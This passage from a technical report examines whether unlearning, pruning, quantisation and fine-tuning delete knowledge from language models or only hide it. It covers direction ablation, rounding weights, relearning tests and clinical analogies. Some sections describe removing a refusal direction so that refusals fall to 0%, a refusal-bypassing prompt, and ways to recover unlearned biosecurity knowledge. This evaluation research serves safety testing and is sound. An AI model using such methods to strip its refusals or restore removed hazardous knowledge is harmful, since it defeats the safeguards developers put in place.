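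### Six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B

Another way to test for hidden knowledge is to remove the part of the activations that unlearning added. An independent experimenter tried this on six published versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each made to unlearn biosecurity material by a different method. The original model scored 73.2% on the WMDP biosecurity questions.

The experimenter first checked whether the models were just refusing to answer. Earlier work had found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in the activations, which can be subtracted. Only the version unlearned with ILU-RMU, a variant of RMU, had a clean refusal direction. Removing it cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 0% but did not improve the biosecurity score, and the confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 points. For the other five versions, the test did not show whether refusal was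 hiding knowledge.

The second test used a method from Arditi and Chughtai. It computes the average difference between the original and unlearned models' activations on forget-set prompts, then removes that direction from the unlearned model.

| Unlearning method | Share of lost points recovered | Score before removal | Score after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 64% | 26.6% | 56.4% |
| ILU-RMU | 61% | 34.3% | 57.9% |
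| RMU | 57% | 28.0% | 53.9% |
| IDK-AP | 19% | 34.9% | 42.1% |

Removing random directions or a matched control direction did not produce a significant recovery, and scores on general questions stayed flat. The researchers used the original model to help find the direction, but a single direction used for every question can't contain hundreds of answers. The models must therefore have retained much of what they needed to choose the right option. Arditi and Chughtai had found a similar recovery in an RMU version of Zephyr-7B, the kind of model in which Jang and colleagues' probes detected no meaningful information.

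The written answers were less convincing. In a sample of RMU answers that changed after the removal, the explanation supported the right option in 40% of cases, contradicted the choice or made no sense in 37%, and gave no support for a correct choice in the remaining 23%. Explanations were also contradictory or incoherent for 37% of the questions that the RMU model had got right all along, compared with about 7% for the original model. The experiment therefore could not clearly distinguish recovered knowledge from a shift towards the right letter, or either from general damage to the model's writing.

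The NPO model shows the problem most clearly, because it produced incoherent text whatever the question. The GradDiff model and a variant of the NPO model showed no confirmed recovery, but both were also badly damaged, so they may have lost the knowledge or may have been unable to use it. Retraining on school mathematics, which contains no biology, raised the RMU model's score to 69.5%.

### Pruned and quantised models

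Researchers who study the internals of compressed models mostly look for where the damage is. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) gave models sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to ...". They measured how far the logit for "Mary" exceeded the logit for "John", and how much each attention head, a component that moves information between words, contributed to that difference.

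In a model with 410 million weights, the researchers used a deliberately crude method to round ten of the heads that retrieve the name to 4 bits. The contribution of those heads fell by 1.70, but the lead fell by only 0.54 because other parts of the model compensated for about two thirds of the loss. An evaluator who examined only the damaged heads would have overestimated the harm. Larger models compensated less. When the researchers switched off heads that together contributed 0.5 to the lead, the smallest model recovered completely, while one with 12 billion weights still lost 0.38.

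Finding the damage may not be enough to repair it. Sathyanarayanan and Xu used patching to trace retrieval failures in their quantised models to a few dozen attention heads, with no single head responsible. Neither keeping those heads at 8 bits nor steering them fixed the problem.

*From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) studies factual recall in models with rounded weights and separates two kinds of failure. In signal degradation, the components still work but pass on less precise information. In computation collapse, essential components stop working, and compensating for small errors is no longer enough. Signal degradation is closer to losing access to a fact than to losing the fact itself, although the lost precision may include the detail that distinguishes one date from another.

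Repairs that add activations need the same caution as patching from an intact model. *Restoring Pruned Large Language Models via Lost Component Compensation* (2025) estimated what pruning had removed from the outputs of attention heads and added it back, which restored much of the performance. The later layers could evidently still use the signal. But the result doesn't show that the pruned model had kept that signal, because the repair supplied it.

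### What internal tests add and what they require

If a solved example or a higher token limit restores the answers, that is more direct evidence of an ability than any probe. Internal tests are most useful when such help has failed. They can show that a model's activations still encode the right date even though the model never gives it, and patching can narrow down which layers fail to use it. This matters especially for unlearning, because anyone who has the weights can alter those layers.

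Output probabilities may be available through an ordinary API, but probes and patching require access to activations, which usually means having the weights. Cross-model patching also needs models with matching layers, so structured pruning that changes a layer's width can rule it out. The computation is light. Lee and colleagues scored a model with 8 billion weights in about three minutes on one graphics card.

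The never-trained reference is much harder to obtain, since few developers can afford to retrain a large model without the material. Lee and colleagues found that their second stage alone ranked the 150 models almost identically, but without the retain model, no fixed score corresponds to complete removal. A developer can instead teach a model some invented facts, keep a copy from before that training as the reference, and then compress the new model or make it unlearn the facts. The result applies most safely to facts learned this way, which may be easier to remove than facts that appeared throughout the model's original training.

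## Retrain the model briefly and compare it with one that never learned

If better prompts, easier formats and probes all fail to reveal an ability, it may be gone, or it may remain in the weights in a form these tests can't detect. An evaluator can investigate further by changing the weights slightly and testing again. The usual change is brief retraining, but that can also reteach a lost ability. Rounding the weights avoids this problem because it can't teach the model anything.

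### Rounding can bring unlearned knowledge back

Zhang and colleagues took models that had unlearned either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels and rounded their weights to 4 bits. With unlearning methods designed to protect the models' other knowledge, the models retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge before rounding and 83% after.

In its simplest form, rounding applies a fixed rule to the weights and uses no other data, so it can't add a sentence from a novel. If the rounded model recites one, that sentence must already have been in the unlearned model's weights.

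The knowledge returns because unlearning usually changes the weights very little. Developers keep the changes small to protect the rest of the model. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was at most 0.00001 for unlearning in three benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues cite. It reached 0.0003 when Llama 3 8B was first trained. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.42 to 0.41, rounding to the nearest 0.1 turns both values into 0.4 and erases the change.

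A change of 0.01 moves only about one weight in ten across a rounding boundary, as when 0.455 and 0.445 become 0.5 and 0.4. At 8 bits the step would be about 0.0055, so 0.42 and 0.41 would become 0.419 and 0.408, and rounding would preserve the change. This fits the finding that the 8-bit models scored about the same as the unrounded ones.

The table gives results for the Harry Potter novels. The first two columns measure how closely a model continues passages from the novels, and the next two measure its answers about related material it was meant to keep. Both scales run from 0 to 100.

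| Model | Novels, before rounding | Novels, 4 bits | Kept material, before rounding | Kept material, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 | 66.9 | 50.5 |
| Never-trained reference | 14.3 | 13.6 | 74.5 | 62.0 |
| Gradient ascent, holding retain-set probabilities steady | 13.0 | 75.6 | 33.7 | 51.3 |
| NPO with training on the retain set | 0.4 | 66.0 | 58.6 | 53.2 |
| Gradient ascent with training on the retain set | 0.0 | 17.9 | 44.2 | 51.9 |
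| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The reference model was trained on the related material but not the novels. Its score hardly changes after rounding, so rounding alone doesn't make a model recite them. The score of 75.6 in the third row is 89% of the original model's score at 4 bits. That same model's score on the kept material also rises to almost exactly the original's, so rounding reversed the side effects of unlearning as well as the forgetting.

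The model in the last row recovers nothing, but it also scores zero on the material it was meant to keep, so it is too badly damaged for the test to show whether the novels are still in its weights. One measure may not be enough, as the row above shows. After rounding, that model recites little more than the reference, yet its score on questions about the novels rises from 2.9 to 33.7. This is close to the original model's 36.8 at 4 bits, while the reference scores 24.1.

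Zhang and colleagues also designed an unlearning method, SURE, to withstand rounding. It uses a higher learning rate but updates only the parts of the model that matter most for the forget set. When they added it to NPO with retain-set training, the score for reciting the novels stayed at 0.0 after rounding, compared with 66.0 without SURE. The side effects varied, and with one of the gradient-ascent methods, a truthfulness score fell from 35.1 to 0.2. The results also depended heavily on the settings.

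Resistance to rounding doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone either. A different version of NPO with SURE scored 37.8 on questions about the novels before rounding and 36.9 after, well above the never-trained reference both times. SURE makes changes large enough to survive rounding, so failing to recover knowledge by rounding is weak evidence that it was removed. A developer who plans to compress an unlearned model should still test the compressed version, because people will use that one.

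### How much faster a model relearns

Relearning means briefly retraining a degraded model to see how fast an ability returns. If a model gives the right date after retraining on that date, it may have recovered the old knowledge or learned the date again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that without a reliable baseline, the number of training steps doesn't show which happened. If the degraded model needs ten steps, a model that had never seen the date might need only ten as well.

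The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus faced a similar problem when he studied his own memory in the 19th century. He memorised lists of syllables, waited, and measured how much less time he needed to learn them again. A list that he could no longer recite might still take less time than it had at first. He called the difference savings, usually expressed as a share of the original effort:

savings = (effort to learn − effort to relearn) / effort to learn

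For a language model, effort can be measured as the number of training steps needed to answer, say, 90% of the questions correctly. Ebbinghaus could compare relearning with his own first attempt, but a language model learns most facts from a huge mixture of text, so nobody knows how many steps each one took. A model that never learned the facts can provide the comparison instead. If it needs 100 steps and the unlearned model needs 20, the savings are (100 − 20) / 100 = 80%.

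Both models need the same questions, learning rate and number of examples per step. Even then, the unlearned model might learn faster for a reason unrelated to the old facts, such as being more used to the question format. The evaluator can check by teaching both models some newly invented facts of the same kind. If both need about 100 steps for these, the savings are specific to the old facts. If the unlearned model again needs only 20, its advantage is general, and the evaluator can't use it to tell whether the model remembers the old facts.

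Damage can hide savings in the same way by slowing all learning. Deeb and Roger also note that some protective methods deliberately make a model harder to fine-tune. Such a model could need 100 steps, like the reference model, even though the facts are still in its weights.

### Retrain on some facts and test on others

The savings measure trains a model on the same facts that it tests. Deeb and Roger keep the two apart:

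1. Choose facts that the original model knows and that nobody could work out from one another.
2. Make the model unlearn all of them.
3. Retrain it on some of them.
4. Test it on the rest.

The year of one event gives no clue to the year of an unrelated event. But if unlearning suppressed both years in the same way, retraining on one may lift the suppression from the other. If the model then gives the second year correctly, it can't have learned that year from the retraining data.

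The experiments used Llama 3 8B and three sets of facts it had learned in its original training: the years of 20th-century events, questions from MMLU and questions from WMDP. The researchers first removed WMDP questions that tested skills or relied on the same information as other questions, and they took the MMLU training and test questions from different groups of subjects. Each retraining run used 628 questions, and each test used another 157. The unlearning used plain text, while the retraining and tests used multiple-choice questions.

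The original model received the same retraining, which allowed them to calculate a recovery rate on the test questions:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after retraining

Among versions that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on material they were meant to keep, the rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and training on wrong answers. Deeb and Roger conclude that these methods had hidden most of the information without removing it.

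The recovery rate doesn't correct for guessing, so it somewhat overstates recovery. If the original model scores 70% on four-option questions and the unlearned model scores 61.6%, the recovery rate is 88%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores lowers it to 36.6 / 45 = 81%. A model that had lost everything would still have a recovery rate of 25 / 70 = 36% by guessing.

Deeb and Roger also tried several learning rates and reported the best accuracy on the test questions. With only 157 questions, choosing the best of several results can add a few points by luck. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing the learning rate using a third set of facts. Neither problem is large enough to explain recovery rates this high.

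#### What would count as removal

Deeb and Roger define removal by asking what would have happened if the answer had been different. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, the original model's weights would have been slightly different. Unlearning has fully removed the fact only if the unlearned weights would have been the same in both cases, apart from random variation in training. In mathematical terms:

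I(unlearned weights; answer) = 0

Here I is the mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. If it is zero, no method can recover the answer from the weights. Many answers can be partly guessed. For example, anyone who knows what the organisation does can rule out the 15th century. The definition therefore applies only to choices that are practically impossible to guess, such as between 1948 and 1949.

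This standard concerns the weights, but a probe reads only the activations they produce. A failed probe is therefore a reason to try retraining before concluding that the knowledge is gone.

#### Invented facts and compressed models

To ensure the facts were independent, Deeb and Roger also taught the model random birth years for invented people and then made it unlearn them. Their results suggest that testing on facts taught this way can make unlearning look more robust than it is for facts learned in the original training.

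The design needs more caution with pruned or quantised models. Unlearning suppresses many answers in the same way, so reversing it for some can help the others, but rounding the weights might damage each fact separately. Suppose the firm with the product catalogue keeps its 4-bit weights fixed, adds a small trainable component and trains it on the warranty periods of 150 products. If rounding mainly disturbed the way the model writes its answers, the score on the other 150 products should recover too. If rounding damaged each warranty period separately, the answers for those products will stay wrong. The firm would also need to write a new claim first, because its original one ruled out retraining.

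If the degraded model's score on the other 150 products recovers, and a model that never learned about them improves less with the same training, that is good evidence that the degraded model had kept those facts. If the score stays low, the facts may be lost, or the retraining may have been too brief or unsuitable.

### When every test except retraining fails

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) applied several recovery tests to the same unlearned model. They used gradient ascent to make Yi-6B, a six-billion-weight model, unlearn scientific abstracts and computer code through 100 successive removal requests. Its accuracy on this material fell from 78.90% to zero.

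| Recovery test | Accuracy on the unlearned material |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00% |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 0.00% |
| Five examples in the prompt | 0.01% |
| Reworded prompts | 0.03% |
| A prompt designed to get past refusals | 0.03% |
| Retraining | 78.21% |

The four failed tests before the last row all leave the weights unchanged or almost unchanged, so they can easily fail for the same reason. Together they are much weaker evidence than four independent failures, but an evaluator who stopped there might have reported that the knowledge was gone.

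The reason seems to be that the whole model had stopped working. Xu and colleagues report that a version unlearned at a slightly lower learning rate fell from 65.5% to 6.2% accuracy on material it was meant to keep and from 39.6% to zero on school mathematics, and did no better than guessing on a multiple-choice test of common sense. A model in this state can't use an example in its prompt, so testing it with examples can't show what it remembers. Testing its general abilities first would have revealed that it had stopped working.

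#### What was in the retraining data

The 78.21% would mean little if the retraining had taught the material again. Xu and colleagues do not specify the data for that row, but they used the unlearned material in most of their other retraining runs. They also retrained the same model on three kinds of data in different amounts. The first column gives the amount as a share of the forget set's size.

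| Amount of data | From the forget set | From the retain set | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.28% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| 30% | 75.77% | 11.24% | 6.48% |
| 60% | 77.13% | 45.24% | 38.83% |
| 100% | 79.20% | 75.86% | 65.66% |

Retraining on the unrelated text, which was chosen to differ from the forget set, raised accuracy from zero to 65.66%. Retraining on a tenth of the forget set instead raised it to 67.28%. If the test covered the whole forget set evenly, that tenth could account for at most 10 points of the gain, so most of the recovery must have come from something the model already had.

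It is less clear what that was, because the comparison doesn't include a model that was never trained on these documents. A model with a general command of scientific prose and code can predict much of an abstract or program it has never seen. Some of the 65.66% may reflect the return of that general skill rather than memory of the particular documents. Giving a model that never saw the documents the same retraining on unrelated text would separate the two.

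The results for school mathematics are easier to interpret. The version unlearned at the slightly lower learning rate scored zero. After Xu and colleagues retrained it on the forget set, which consists of abstracts and code, it scored 39.9%, about the same as the original model's 39.6%. Brief retraining on abstracts and code is unlikely to teach a model to solve school word problems from scratch, so the model had almost certainly kept this ability while scoring zero.

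Retraining can also raise a score above the original. With another unlearning method, accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 77.6%, then rose to 83.8% after retraining on that set. The 4.9 points above the original score can't be recovered knowledge. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning followed by relearning may strengthen useful features in the model. A simpler explanation is that the model may have benefited from seeing the material again. Giving the intact model the same retraining would help to decide between these explanations.

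#### When retraining fails too

Xu and colleagues call forgetting reversible if retraining restores the original score, and catastrophic if unlearning also ruins the knowledge that the model was meant to keep. With a learning rate several times higher, Yi-6B's forgetting was both irreversible and catastrophic. Even after retraining on the forget set, the model scored only 2.1% on that set and 1.8% on the material it was meant to keep. It could no longer learn the chosen documents through brief retraining or do much else, so its low scores aren't evidence that unlearning removed those documents in particular.

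A developer wants forgetting that is irreversible but leaves the rest of the model intact. Xu and colleagues found one method that seemed to come close, by updating only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 27.8% and rose only to 31.5% after retraining on unrelated text. Accuracy on the retain set was 53.5% after retraining, 12 points below the original. They call the forgetting "seemingly irreversible", and the caution is justified because they retrained only on retain-set or unrelated text in these experiments. In their other experiment, small amounts of forget-set text had reversed forgetting far more effectively than either.

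### Give both models the same retraining budget

Tests that only change the prompt put a lower limit on what a model can be made to do, since a better prompt might succeed. They also leave out what someone with the weights could do. In 2025, researchers compared methods for removing harmful abilities using five prompt attacks and six attacks that altered the model's activations or weights. A model's resistance to the second kind predicted its resistance to new prompt attacks and gave a cautious estimate of the risk. The researchers also undid leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning.

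Recovery in 16 steps is a warning to someone deciding whether to publish a model's weights, whatever the cause, because the ability takes little training to obtain. It is weaker evidence about whether the unlearned model had kept the knowledge. The unlearned model would have needed only 20% fewer steps than a never-trained reference that took 20, but 96% fewer than one that took 400.

*Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) requires this comparison. It is an open-source framework for running and testing unlearning methods on models that handle both images and text. The evaluator retrains the unlearned model and a reference model that learned only the retain set, using the same number of examples, training steps and trainable weights, and the same learning rate. The retraining data may be related to the forgotten material but can't include the test questions. The evaluator reports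 recovery after several different amounts of retraining, along with any change on material the model was meant to keep.

Invented figures show why several budgets are needed:

| Training steps | Unlearned model | Never-trained reference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 25% | 1 point |
| 20 | 57% | 30% | 27 points |
| 100 | 66% | 44% | 22 points |
| 1,000 | 70% | 68% | 2 points |

The unlearned model reaches 70% after 1,000 steps, but the reference learns almost as much from the same data. The evidence for retained knowledge is the unlearned model's 27-point lead after 20 steps. Chen and colleagues therefore don't accept the final score after unlimited retraining as sufficient evidence.

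The same reference helps to identify models that resist recovery because they are damaged. In a comparison of ten unlearning methods, gradient ascent alone scored highest for robustness, a combined measure of resistance to retraining and other attacks. It scored 0.881, while the reference that had never seen the material scored 0.776. But it scored 0.066 for general usefulness, compared with the reference's 0.444. A model that appears to resist recovery better than one with nothing to recover is probably bad at answering in general, and Chen and colleagues give much the same explanation.

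Even when both models get the same amount of retraining, the unlearned model may learn more slowly because of damage, so the test with newly invented facts is still useful.

### Ordinary fine-tuning can hide knowledge too

A model can lose access to facts even when nobody is trying to remove them. When developers fine-tune a model on new material, its scores on older material often fall. In 2025, Zheng and colleagues used the term "spurious forgetting" for cases where the knowledge survives and brief training on a few old examples restores the score. They attributed the fall to a loss of alignment with the old task, meaning the model could no longer apply what it knew to that kind of question.

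Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, found a case in which the facts came back without any old examples. They trained a small model on biographies of two groups of 2,000 invented people, A and B. Each person had six attributes, such as an employer and a birthplace. The researchers split the possible answers in half between the groups, so that, for example, people in group A came only from one set of cities and people in group B only from the other. Once the model had learned all the biographies, they fine-tuned it on 500 new people.

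The result depended on the new people's answers. If these came from both halves, recall of the old facts declined slowly and steadily. If they came only from group B's half, recall of group A's facts went through three phases:

- **Collapse:** it fell quickly, before the model had learned the new facts.
- **Recovery:** it partly returned as the model learned the new facts, although no fact about group A appeared in the training.
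- **Erosion:** it then declined slowly and did not return.

No one retrained the model on group A, so the recovery can't be fresh learning. An evaluator who tested the model only at its lowest point would have seen a much heavier loss than one who tested it later.

#### Why the facts disappear and return

Palit and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a much simpler network and worked out the mechanism. Questions about different people's home towns have much in common, so the model represents them in similar ways. When it learns that the new people all come from group B's cities, the update also moves its representations of everyone else. To a first approximation:

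movement of an old fact's representation = −α × average error on the new facts

Here α measures how much the questions have in common. The movement is the same for every old fact. It makes group B's cities more probable for everybody, and group A's cities less probable as a result, but it largely preserves the differences between individual people. Even at the lowest point, the simple network ranked the right answer first among group A's answers for most facts.

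The shared movement happens much faster than learning about individuals. In the simple network, α was 0.5 and there were 128 new facts. An error that all the new facts share affects every representation with a weight of 0.5. That is 64 times the weight of an error specific to one fact, which affects that fact's own representation with a weight of 1/128.

The recovery depends on normalisation, a standard step that rescales each representation to a fixed length. Suppose the part that distinguishes one person from another has length 3 and the shared shift, at right angles to it, has length 4. Their combined length is 5, so rescaling to length 1 shrinks the individual part to 0.6. With a shift of 40, it would shrink to 0.07. This shrinking helps the model at first, because the individual parts for the new people still point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the new people, the shift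 weakens right answers, so further training reduces it and the old facts become readable again. When the researchers removed normalisation from the simple network, the collapse was permanent.

They tested the explanation in the larger model by subtracting the average change in the logits for each attribute. This removed the collapse and left only the slow erosion. An average over everyone in group A can't contain each person's home town, so the correction didn't supply the answers.

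#### A pretrained model

The biographies were designed to produce this effect, so Palit and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 1B, a general language model with about a billion weights. They tracked 422 facts the model already knew and fine-tuned it on one of two sets of new facts. One set described invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities, nationalities and languages. The other contained 1,415 facts, each naming the company that makes a real product.

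Recall of the old facts fell in both cases. With the invented people it recovered, though the collapse was deeper and longer with 1,000 people than with 250. With the real products it never recovered. The researchers suggest this is because a product's name gives a hint about its maker, as a car model suggests a carmaker. If so, the shared shift stays useful for the new facts, and training does not push the model to reverse it. This explanation is uncertain because the invented people and the real products also differ in other ways.

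They then removed the strongest direction from the change that fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix. The model could again recall most of the old facts, even after fine-tuning on the real products. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Much of the apparently permanent forgetting was therefore a loss of access to the facts.

This repair needs the original weights, because the evaluator has to know what fine-tuning changed. It moves the model partway back towards those weights, and it reduced recall of the new facts. To check whether the repair was simply undoing the fine-tuning, Palit and colleagues compared repaired and unrepaired models that had the same accuracy on the new facts. Once the new facts were partly learned, the repaired model recalled more of the old facts than the unrepaired one.

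Someone who has only the fine-tuned model can't make that correction, but can retrain it briefly on some of the old facts and test it on others, as Deeb and Roger did with unlearned models. The model should recover the other facts too if the shared shift caused the loss, but should still get them wrong if they eroded individually. If the developer saved copies of the model during fine-tuning, testing several of them takes even less compute because it requires no retraining. A score that falls and then rises without any old material in the training data is direct evidence that the model still had the knowledge when its score was low.

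## Examine which items are lost

Two degraded models can both score 55% even though one misses the same questions every time and the other misses a different set whenever the wording changes. To tell them apart, the evaluator has to record the results for each question. Neuropsychologists use such records to decide whether a patient has lost the meaning of a word or can't retrieve it.

### The clinical signs of a lost word

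In 1979, Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice proposed telling lost word knowledge from inaccessible word knowledge by looking at which words a patient fails on and what helps:

| Sign | Lost | Inaccessible |
|---|---|---|
| The same words fail on every test | Yes | Often not |
| Rare words fail first | Yes | Little or no effect |
| A cue, such as the first sound, helps | Hardly | Often |

Semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys the meanings of words, fits the pattern of a lost ability. *Semantic dementia*, an article for clinicians, describes a patient who was asked what we call a small seat without a back and replied "a table". Such patients may still name a book but not an accordion, and may call a harp an "instrument". Giving the first letter of the word, or three words to choose from, can help someone with Alzheimer's disease but not someone with semantic dementia.

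Semantic aphasia, which can follow a stroke, fits the "inaccessible" column. According to *Disorders of representation and control in semantic cognition*, these patients are inconsistent even within a single task and respond well to cues. They still have the knowledge but can't always control how they use it. *The contribution of executive control to semantic cognition* found that word frequency had little effect on their performance. This may be because common words have many associations, and choosing among them takes more control than these patients have.

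*The semantic storage loss score* makes cueing part of a sequence of tests. The patient names pictures, then hears the first two sounds of each name they missed, and finally points to the right picture in a set. This is like going from written answers to hints and then to multiple choice. *Modeling the Mental Lexicon as Part of Long-Term and Working Memory* points out that a cue also fails if the patient never learned the word. An evaluator can rule this out by keeping only questions that the intact model answered correctly.

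The same patient can have lost some items and have trouble accessing others. *Semantic Dementia Shows both Storage and Access Disorders of Semantic Memory* describes three patients who failed on particular items in both naming and matching, which suggests loss. They could name other items from a photograph shown for 300 milliseconds but did much worse when it appeared for only 20, which suggests a problem with access.

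Rapp and Caramazza (1993), in *On the distinction between deficits of access and deficits of storage*, objected that the signs are not based on a theory of access. Without an account of how retrieval works, nobody can say which errors a retrieval fault should cause. If retrieving a rare word takes a stronger signal, for example, a fault that weakens the signal would make the same rare words fail every time, even though they were still stored. *Evaluating semantic control with transcranial magnetic stimulation* identifies four main theories of access deficits since Warrington and Shallice's work, none of which explains all the findings.

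### Forgotten memories in mice

In 2015, Ryan and colleagues evoked a memory in amnesic mice by stimulating the cells that had encoded it. *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* reports a similar experiment on memories that mice naturally forget as they grow up:

1. Mice received foot shocks in a box when they were 17 days old. The researchers labelled brain cells involved in forming the memory so that blue light could activate them later.
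2. At 63 days, the researchers put the mice in a different box and switched the light on and off every three minutes.
3. The mice froze, a sign of fear, much more when the light was on.

A control group had just as many labelled cells but had received no shocks, and the light did not make those mice freeze. Like a never-trained reference, this control shows that the stimulation alone doesn't produce the response. *Optogenetics*, a review, describes the same kind of recovery in mice with early Alzheimer's-type amnesia.

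*Restoring access to long-term social recognition memories disrupted by sleep deprivation* (2026) suggests that activating the cells with light may also act as a learning-like event, so the animal may relearn the memory rather than regain access to it. This matters most when researchers test the animal days later with the light off. Retraining a model also risks teaching it the items it now fails, rather than restoring its access to them.

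The original box is a strong cue, so a mouse that shows no fear when it returns there has failed despite the cue. If it fails every time, its memory looks lost by two of the three clinical signs, but the right stimulation may still bring the memory back.

### What perplexity measures

Sathyanarayanan and Xu's study of 4-bit activation quantisation offers the same kind of item-by-item evidence for language models. It starts from perplexity, which developers often use to tune compression. A model reads a text and gives a probability to each token that actually comes next:

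perplexity = e^(average of −log probability)

A model that gave every actual next token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8. Higher values mean worse predictions.

Sathyanarayanan and Xu rounded the activations of four models with roughly 2 to 4 billion weights each. Before rounding, they applied a rotation, a reversible step that spreads unusually large values across many positions so that the rounding grid can be finer. They then asked 1,000 questions from each of TriviaQA and NQ-Open. The tests were closed-book, so the prompt contained no passage with the answer. The table shows the changes from each intact model at the best settings.

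| Model | Rise in perplexity | Fall in TriviaQA accuracy | Fall in NQ-Open accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7% | 10% | 15% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6% | 14% | 11% |
| Qwen3-4B | 10% | 13% | 23% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16% | 17% | 22% |

Perplexity can stay low when a model loses rare facts, because most tokens in ordinary text don't depend on them. Suppose ten tokens in a passage of 1,000 state such facts, and quantisation lowers the probability of each from 0.5 to 0.05. The average negative log-probability per token rises by only 0.023, so perplexity rises by about 2%, although the model may now get all ten facts wrong.

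The percentages in the table are on different scales, so a fall in accuracy twice as large as the rise in perplexity doesn't mean twice the damage. Still, in 33 of the 34 pairs of settings that Sathyanarayanan and Xu compared within the same model, the setting with the larger rise in perplexity also lost more closed-book accuracy.

Trouble writing short answers is unlikely to explain the losses. The prompt already contained five solved examples, and a single example was enough to restore many of the answers in Wen and colleagues' pruned model. At the tuned settings, scores also fell by at most 6% on CoQA, which asks for short answers about a passage in the prompt. The comparison isn't perfect, because CoQA gives partial credit for overlapping words while the closed-book tests require an exact match.

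### Which questions the quantised models missed

At its best 4-bit setting, each model lost 139 to 164 questions that it had answered correctly before quantisation and gained 44 to 58 that it had answered wrongly. Sathyanarayanan and Xu conclude that quantisation removes knowledge rather than just adding noise to the answers, because they would expect noise to produce more similar numbers of losses and gains.

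If a degraded model loses more correct answers than it gains, that is weak evidence that it has lost an ability. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so a random disturbance can turn a right answer into any of the wrong ones but can correct a mistake only by producing the right one. Losses should therefore outnumber gains even if the disturbance erases no ability.

The overlap between the questions lost in different settings is more informative. Pairs of quantised versions of the same model lost 1.1 to 2.6 times as many questions in common as they would have if their losses were independent. For example, if one version loses 20% of the questions and the other loses 25%, independent losses would overlap on 5% of the questions, so an overlap of 10% gives a ratio of 2. Versions with similar perplexity overlapped most. A ratio near 1 can be hard to interpret when the damage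 is severe, because two versions that lose 30% and 65% of the questions can't have a ratio above about 1.5, even if the second loses every question that the first does.

Unlike a patient, a model using greedy decoding should give the same answer to the same prompt every time, so repeating the test unchanged adds no information. The evaluator has to vary something that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the wording of the question or the random rotation applied before rounding, and count how often the model fails each question.

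#### Rare facts

Sathyanarayanan and Xu estimated how widely known each fact is by counting how many of the other three intact models could answer the question. At the best 4-bit settings, models lost 43–51% of the facts that no other model got right, but only 6–9% of the facts that all three others got right. The exception was Qwen3-1.7B, which lost 19% of the facts that all three others got right.

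The models lost rare facts more often than widely known ones, even when they had been about equally sure of both. Sathyanarayanan and Xu measured the probability each intact model assigned to the right answer and compared questions with similar probabilities. The models lost 38–56% of the facts that no other model knew and 9–12% of those that all three others knew. In a statistical model of the losses, each additional model that knew a fact multiplied the odds of losing it by 0.46. If a fact that no other model knew had a 50% chance of being lost, the chance would fall to 32% if one other model knew it, 17% if two did and 9% if all three did. The model's own confidence added little to the prediction.

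### The matched-noise control

Quantisation might specifically affect rare facts, or any disturbance of the same size might affect them first. Sathyanarayanan and Xu tested this by replacing the rounding error with two kinds of random noise. One kept the size of each error and chose its sign at random. The other was Gaussian noise with the same average power as the error in each activation channel. They used a less carefully tuned setting, so the losses are larger than before.

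| Disturbance | Questions lost by Llama-3.2-3B, of 777 | Questions lost by Qwen3-1.7B, of 499 |
|---|---|---|
| Real rounding error | 227 | 211 |
| Same sizes, random signs | 242 | 226 |
| Gaussian noise | 506 | 247 |

Random signs did about as much damage as the real error. In Llama, Gaussian noise did far more damage, although perplexity was almost the same (8.94 against 8.84). The pattern across rare and common facts was similar, so rare facts seem vulnerable to disturbance in general.

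Noise added while a model runs can't delete anything from its stored weights, but it still made the model fail on rare items first, a pattern that clinicians associate with lost knowledge.

### Was the knowledge removed?

In Sathyanarayanan and Xu's main experiments, the weights stay at full precision and only the activations are rounded. Turning off the rounding restores the original model and its answers. The answers they describe as "knowledge being removed" are therefore lost from the deployed system, not from the weights.

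They also ran versions with 4-bit weights, and Llama's TriviaQA accuracy fell by 24% instead of 10%. In these versions, turning off the activation rounding may recover only part of the loss, because the weights stay rounded. An evaluator can separate the two effects by testing the 4-bit weights with unrounded activations on the same questions.

In Sathyanarayanan and Xu's results, the losses overlap between quantisers and affect rare facts first. In a patient, those would be two signs that the knowledge is lost. But the models' weights still hold the knowledge, so the same two signs can't establish that it is gone from a model. Sathyanarayanan and Xu don't compare their models with patients, so applying the clinical signs to their results is an inference.

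A threshold could make rare facts fail first and make the same facts fail under every quantiser. Suppose rounding lowers the logit of each right answer by 0.5 to 1.5 relative to the highest-scoring wrong answer. A fact with an original lead of 0.3 will fail under every quantiser, while one with a lead of 3 will always survive. Rare facts will show both patterns if their leads are usually small.

The check on confidence doesn't rule out the threshold explanation, because it used the probability of the right answer rather than its lead over the next most likely answer. Two answers with the same probability can have very different leads. An evaluator can test this by measuring the lead in the intact model and checking whether it predicts which questions the degraded model loses. If facts with equal leads are still lost at different rates depending on how widely known they are, the threshold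 explanation is incomplete.

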